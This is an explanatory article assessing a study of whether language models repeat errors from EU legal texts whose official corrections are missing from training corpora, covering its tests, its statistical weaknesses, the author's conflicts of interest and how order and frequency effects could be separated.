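The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second when the passages were unlabelled, but chose the corrected text 99% to 100% of the time when they were labelled. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, chose the corrected text 65% of the time with labels. The labelled version was an easy test because the labels identified the correction. It also doesn't show whether the same labels would work in training data. Disclaimers in Slocum and colleagues' training documents had little effect on plausible claims.

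Gracia could not trace the models' answers to the datasets. The study compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the same model before that training. Gracia predicted that the legal model would prefer erroneous passages at least 5 percentage points more often, but it preferred them in 53.0% of pairs and the original model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both were masked models, an older design that fills in gaps in a text, so the result is weak evidence about the five models that answered the questions. The link between the missing corrections and the wrong answers remains unproven.

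There are other reasons for caution. One AI model, Claude, wrote the questions, classified the errors and judged the answers, and a law student checked only selected examples. The study had no control questions about passages that the EU never corrected, so part of the 45% could reflect general weakness on legal detail. Gracia has also applied for patents and co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells knowledge tools to businesses. The finding about the datasets is the strongest, because Gracia published the data and anyone can search the same files for the erroneous passages.

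A missing correction can easily look like a primacy effect. Suppose a model says that companies must keep drivers' records for one year. Someone who compared only the publication dates would conclude that the model had favoured the earlier claim over the later one. But if the corpus contained no copy of the correction notice, the model was trained on only the earlier claim. A rare correction can mislead in the same way, since a model trained on four copies of the notice and forty of the original would probably repeat the original under any training order. When Tian and Rizoiu put enough true statements about capital cities into later training, models soon favoured the true value when asked directly.

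Researchers need to know how many copies of each version are in a released model's corpus, and when each copy appeared in training, to separate the effect of order from that of frequency. OLMo and Pythia were released with enough information to do this. In a shuffled run, it is random whether the last copy to appear is the original or the correction. Researchers could therefore collect many facts for which both versions are equally common and check whether the model more often gives the version that appeared last.
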